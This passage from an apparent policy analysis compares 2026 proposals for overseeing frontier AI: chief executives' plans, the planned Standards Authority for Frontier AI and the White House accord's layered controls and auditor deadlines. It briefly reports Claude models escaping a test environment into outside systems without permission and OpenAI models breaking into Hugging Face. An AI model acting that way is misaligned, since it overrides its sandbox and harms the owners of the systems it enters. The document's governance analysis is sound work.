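| | Existing body used as a model | Who would be in charge | Power over a model |
|---|---|---|---|
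| Hassabis | FINRA | An industry-funded body under federal oversight | Voluntary reviews at first, then possibly a condition of access to the US market |
| Amodei | The Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft | A federal agency | Could block a release from the first day |
| Altman | The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites | A US-led international forum | Could use access to frontier models and markets to secure compliance |

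Only Hassabis proposed a self-regulatory organisation. Amodei's proposed agency would take the final decision away from the industry. But all three plans could eventually bind both a developer and its competitors, which would remove much of the temptation to free-ride. This is consistent with Anthropic's and Google's safety frameworks, which argue for industry-wide safeguards. The plans also allowed each chief executive to support strict rules in July without his company having to follow any of them until the government acted.

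Hassabis's essay drew praise from Altman, Elon Musk and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called the framework "excellent". Despite Nadella's praise, Microsoft is not one of the three companies that journalists have named as planning a shared body, and it did not sign the White House accord in September.

In his 12 September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei appealed as much to his competitors as to the government. He wanted developers to coordinate on testing and auditing, and also to slow down together, which started the dispute over an antitrust waiver. The first part was already under way. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had been holding talks before he published. OpenAI publicly confirmed the work three days after the essay, according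 to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

The talks are better evidence than the July essays because the companies put staff time into them before they could gain public credit for it. The talks also make it less likely that OpenAI and Google were only responding to Amodei.

Cohere's Aidan Gomez shared the FTC chairman's worry that new rules would keep smaller competitors out. Hassabis's exemption partly addresses this, because a company well below the frontier would have nothing to submit. But a company that was catching up would come under the rules just as it became a serious competitor. If the leading developers helped write the benchmarks, they would also have some say over when the rules began to apply to it.

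### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

By late September the three companies had a working group and had provisionally named their planned organization the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. They planned to set it up without government oversight and hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

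Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had originally wanted the government involved. The White House considered a public-private body and drafted an executive order for it, but the order stalled. 李 (2026), in the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn's article *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, links this to public objections from Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang. The order also lacked support inside the administration, according to Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. These explanations could both be true, since officials who disliked the idea could cite objections from two of the industry's most powerful executives. The White House then told the three companies to reach an industry consensus before the government got involved.

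Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog* lists four tasks for the Authority:

- supporting outside organisations that test models before release
- writing guidelines for reporting safety and security incidents
- defining what developers' existing voluntary commitments mean in practice
- setting qualifications for independent auditors

Most of this is standard-setting. The third task could be especially useful, because developers currently interpret their own promises. A shared definition would have helped in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex. But the Authority would also need to decide individual cases, and its founders have not said whether it could.

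The working group was still debating whether the Authority should test models itself. Some members argued that it should, because CAISI, the government's testing centre, lacks the resources to test frontier models thoroughly. The centre does look stretched, but the Authority would have to hire from the same small pool of experts and might draw some of them away from the centre. 李 adds that the group had not settled how the two would divide the work or avoid repeating each other's tests.

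This hesitation fits the record of the Frontier Model Forum, whose members share advice and test questions much more readily than results. Companies can agree on common auditor qualifications without disclosing anything about an unreleased model. But a tester with access to all three companies' models would learn a great deal, and each company would at first have to trust an organisation that its two closest competitors had helped design.

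The group's list of possible chief executives for the Authority included Sriram Krishnan, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, and Arati Prabhakar, who directed the White House science office under President Biden. Its shortlist for chair included former Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice and the investor David Friedberg. The group had not yet approached everyone on its lists. Choosing well-known people from both parties would probably help the Authority win over a future government.

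Two possible scientific advisers show how hard it would be to keep the Authority independent. Beth Barnes runs METR, one of OpenAI's outside evaluators, and the Authority would set the qualifications for organisations like hers. Paul Christiano advises CAISI and recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Both have the expertise the Authority needs, but so few people do that strict conflict-of-interest rules would exclude many of the best candidates. It would make more sense for advisers to stay out of decisions that affect their own organisations.

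Membership was also unsettled. The Authority would set the benchmarks for deciding which models need assessment, and the group did not expect the first round to cover Meta or many developers of open models. These developers would avoid some work at first, but if their models became capable enough, they could later come under standards that their competitors had written without them.

One person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum doubted that another organisation would solve much, since companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public worry by creating one. This criticism has some weight because the Authority's enforcement powers were still undefined. Without penalties or government backing, the Authority would resemble the early Responsible Care programme more than FINRA. Some company representatives still hoped for a relationship with the government later.

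Three developers were willing to plan the Authority, but its launch had not been confirmed by early December 2026. It is therefore not yet known whether they would accept a ruling they disliked.

### The White House accord

On 29 September, five days after the news about the Authority, President Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The executives were Amodei, Zuckerberg, Huang, Google's Sundar Pichai, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, and Musk for xAI.

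Zuckerberg was the accord's main author. Gold (2026), in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge*, traces the idea to a conversation Zuckerberg had at a state dinner the week before. He sat next to House Speaker Mike Johnson, and they discussed their concerns about AI regulation (NDTV, *How State Dinner Chat Led To Big Tech's New AI Pact*, 2026). Zuckerberg then worked on principles with Huang and sent a draft to other executives before they met Trump for lunch. Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’*, reports that Huang and administration officials helped shape the text.

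The signatories agreed to four layers of control, which Infosecurity Magazine describes:

| Layer | What it does | Who runs it |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and stop it from getting into systems it shouldn't | The company |
| Internal team | Checks that the controls work and that the company fixes problems | The company |
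| External auditor or evaluator | Assesses independently whether the controls work | An outside organisation working with the company |
| Board committee | Receives reports from the other layers and makes sure the company acts on them | Independent members of the company's board |

Every layer of this arrangement is company-by-company, except for a joint promise to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. The text also says that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense.

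The first layer responds to real incidents. Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and then got into outside systems without permission. OpenAI and Meta had also disclosed incidents. A shared test just before release would have come too late to prevent them.

The internal team may be the most useful layer if it has real authority. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* cites a New York Times report that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about security months before its models broke into Hugging Face. A team that could take such a warning to an independent board committee would have a better chance of being heard. The accord doesn't guarantee that, since the company still decides who is on the team and what it can see.

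The accord changed little for some signatories. AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* notes that companies were already taking some of these steps or had promised to. OpenAI and Anthropic had worked with outside evaluators for years. The auditor requirement probably means more new work for Meta and xAI, which had disclosed much less about their outside testers by late 2025. It counts in Zuckerberg's favour that he drafted a commitment that may require more new work from his own company than from OpenAI. But an audit is cheap for a company of Meta's size, and Meta still sets its own standards and release dates.

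Microsoft and Amazon attended the lunch but did not sign. That doesn't prove that either company opposes outside checks, and Microsoft had already agreed in May to let CAISI test its models. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* also lists guests from AMD and Palantir who didn't sign, but their missing signatures mean very little because those companies are not known for training frontier models.

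### What the signatories said about it

Zuckerberg described the accord as a start, and as something "that the whole industry could come to". Industry-wide agreement is a good reason for modest terms if the alternative is no agreement, and it may also be what the White House wanted when it asked for consensus. But a text that every company can sign within about a week probably doesn't require much that any of them would refuse to do alone.

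Zuckerberg may have had another reason, though he has not stated it. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were designing an authority whose standards might later apply to Meta, and a government order would have strengthened that authority. Under the accord, Meta has an equal place in the meetings on common standards.

Huang told reporters that there was no conflict between innovation and safety, and that developers were "moving together as one". He has a point when the same work serves both, as when a company makes an agent follow its instructions more reliably. A month of testing before each release fits his claim less well, because the developer loses sales even if the tests find nothing. Nvidia sells chips to many AI developers and would lose business if they trained fewer models, so Huang has a commercial reason to prefer rules that don't slow anyone down.

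Amodei was more cautious, saying after the meeting that the technology had "very real risks" and that the way to address them was "still under discussion". He had asked for an agency that could block a release, but the document he signed was voluntary and included no such power. Signing it doesn't show that he had changed his mind, since he may have thought that weak commitments from six companies were better than none, or that Anthropic would lose its influence over later rules if he refused.

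Altman did not sign the accord for OpenAI himself, but he had already asked for more than it contains. On 23 September he told the UN Security Council that OpenAI would slow down, and he called for national and international standards. A day earlier, 21 countries and the European Union had called for international oversight of frontier AI.

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the industry's "self-policing". He argued that outsiders would find it very hard to examine such complex models. He is right about the difficulty, but the accord itself calls for each company to hire an outside auditor, and government testers in the US and Britain already examine frontier models.

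Critics objected mainly to the lack of enforcement. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, questioned putting "so much faith in self-policing" and expected the consequences of hacking incidents to grow as models improve. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argued that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the current race would reduce the harm, because the public suffers the consequences of developers' unsafe decisions. Shri Narayanan, also at the University of Southern California, however, thought the accord balanced regulation with the freedom to innovate, including in safety research.

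Pascal's argument is stronger for risks that a company can pass on to strangers. Developers already face some legal pressure over other risks. OpenAI is being sued over the Hugging Face break-in, and Anthropic warned investors before its stock market listing that its models could expose it to "significant and unpredictable legal claims". Both companies have a financial reason to be able to show a court that an independent auditor checked their controls.

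### The dates agreed in December

The accord had no timetable until 3 December, when the six companies met the administration's AI task force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out the dates they agreed:

| What each company has to do | Due by |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| Sign up an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
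| Make public a plan and schedule for its technical controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt a basic set of in-house rules for those controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to convene independent board members to check that it is keeping to the accord | 31 January 2027 |

The companies gave themselves four weeks to hire an auditor, which favours evaluators they already know. OpenAI could presumably choose one of the four organisations it signed up in November. A company with no existing evaluator would have to find an auditor, agree on access and settle confidentiality terms over the holidays, or sign a short contract and leave the difficult questions for later.

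The order of the deadlines is also a little awkward. Each company must hire its auditor a month before its minimum standards have to be in place, so the auditor may begin without a finished set of rules to check. This could help if the company asks the auditor for advice on the standards, but then the auditor would be judging rules it had helped to write.

The auditors have no deadline for finishing, and the commitments remain voluntary. The wording on the board committee is weaker than the rest. CNA (2026) quotes the White House statement that each company "will aim" to have the committee meet by the end of January, so a company could miss that target and still claim to have kept its promise.

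The standards due in January are internal, and each company sets its own minimum. All six companies could meet the deadline with quite different rules. The commitments also don't require them to publish the standards, so outsiders may find it hard to tell whether the regular meetings have made the standards more similar.

### The two routes compared

The accord and the planned Authority overlap much less than their timing suggests. The table compares them with Hassabis's original proposal.

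| Task | Hassabis's proposal, July | Planned Authority, September | Signed accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing standards | Shared body | Authority | Each company, with regular joint meetings |
| Testing models before release | Shared body, with federal agencies | Outside testers; the Authority's own role undecided | Each company |
| Choosing auditors | Shared body would encourage a wider supply of them | Authority would set their qualifications | Each company hires its own |
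| Handling incidents | Developers work with the body on serious flaws found after release | Authority would write reporting guidelines | Internal team and board committee |
| Stopping a release | Failing the test would eventually block it in the US | No power announced | Each company |
| Government's role | Oversight | None at first | Organises meetings and announces deadlines |

A developer could easily take part in both by hiring its own auditor under the accord and choosing one that met the Authority's qualifications. This would combine joint standards with company-by-company auditing, much as the European Union's rules do. But the auditors will start work before the Authority does. If the Authority opens in 2027, its founders will already have contracts with particular auditors and a reason to write qualifications that those auditors can meet.

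Neither route would fix the main problem that Duflo and colleagues found in Gujarat, which was that plants chose and paid their own auditors. Qualifications alone did not keep those auditors honest. The Authority could fix the problem by assigning auditors and paying them from a common fund, but that is not among its planned tasks.

Membership also differs between the Frontier Model Forum, the planned Authority and the accord.

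| Company | Frontier Model Forum | Planning the Authority | Signed the accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | Yes | No | Yes |
| Microsoft | Yes | No | No |
| Amazon | Yes | No | No |
| SpaceX (xAI) | No | No | Yes |
| Nvidia | No | No | Yes |

Three companies take part in all of these efforts, and they now have several places to discuss the same standards. A company that dislikes a proposal in one place can argue that it belongs in another. The accord's meetings have the broadest mix of companies, including Meta and xAI, so they may be the best place to agree on minimum standards. The Authority has fewer founders, who already agree on more, so it could probably set stricter standards.

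### Which factors explain the choices

The companies gave little sign of trying to save money on tests. Hassabis mentioned funding to say the body would need a lot of it, and the working group's case for joint testing rests on the government's lack of capacity. This fits the earlier estimate that a large developer gains little from splitting the cost of a trial. Delay costs it far more, which may be why the 30-day review in Hassabis's essay had not become a firm commitment by December.

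The accord's flexibility best explains how companies with such different views could agree so quickly. Each signatory keeps its own tests, safeguards, auditor and release dates. The Forum's members took 20 months to agree on sharing information, a much narrower subject, because that agreement required them to give something up.

Being at the frontier seems to matter more than size in explaining which companies are planning the Authority. The three planners are all large, as the free-riding theory predicts, but so are Microsoft, Amazon and Meta, which are not involved. The planners have the most capable models and so the most to lose if a government reacts to an accident by freezing releases, as Anthropic discovered in June. They would also face the Authority's tests whether or not they helped plan it, and would rather help write them.

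Smaller companies had few choices to make. In August the White House invited leading developers to a meeting about how it would handle frontier models, and the resulting rulebook stayed private. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that smaller developers were unhappy about this. A company that can't read the rules can't estimate the cost of complying with them or tell whether a shared body would be cheaper. Public standards from the Authority would at least solve that problem, even for companies with no vote on them.

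The division of labour in the accord fits fairly well with how risks differ between companies. Each company keeps control of its own internal security and monitoring, where a common test would be least useful. The Authority would handle incident reports and auditor qualifications, which are much the same for everyone. Developers might have reached this division by thinking carefully about risk, but they would have reached nearly the same one by sharing only what was easy to share. Tests for biological weapons would distinguish the two explanations, because they suit joint work well but their results are commercially sensitive. By December the developers had not agreed to let a shared body run these tests.

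The choices also depended on what the government would accept. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic first wanted a body with federal oversight and turned to an independent one when the executive order stalled. By signing the accord, they showed they would accept company-by-company auditing, but they could not choose a federally supervised body instead.
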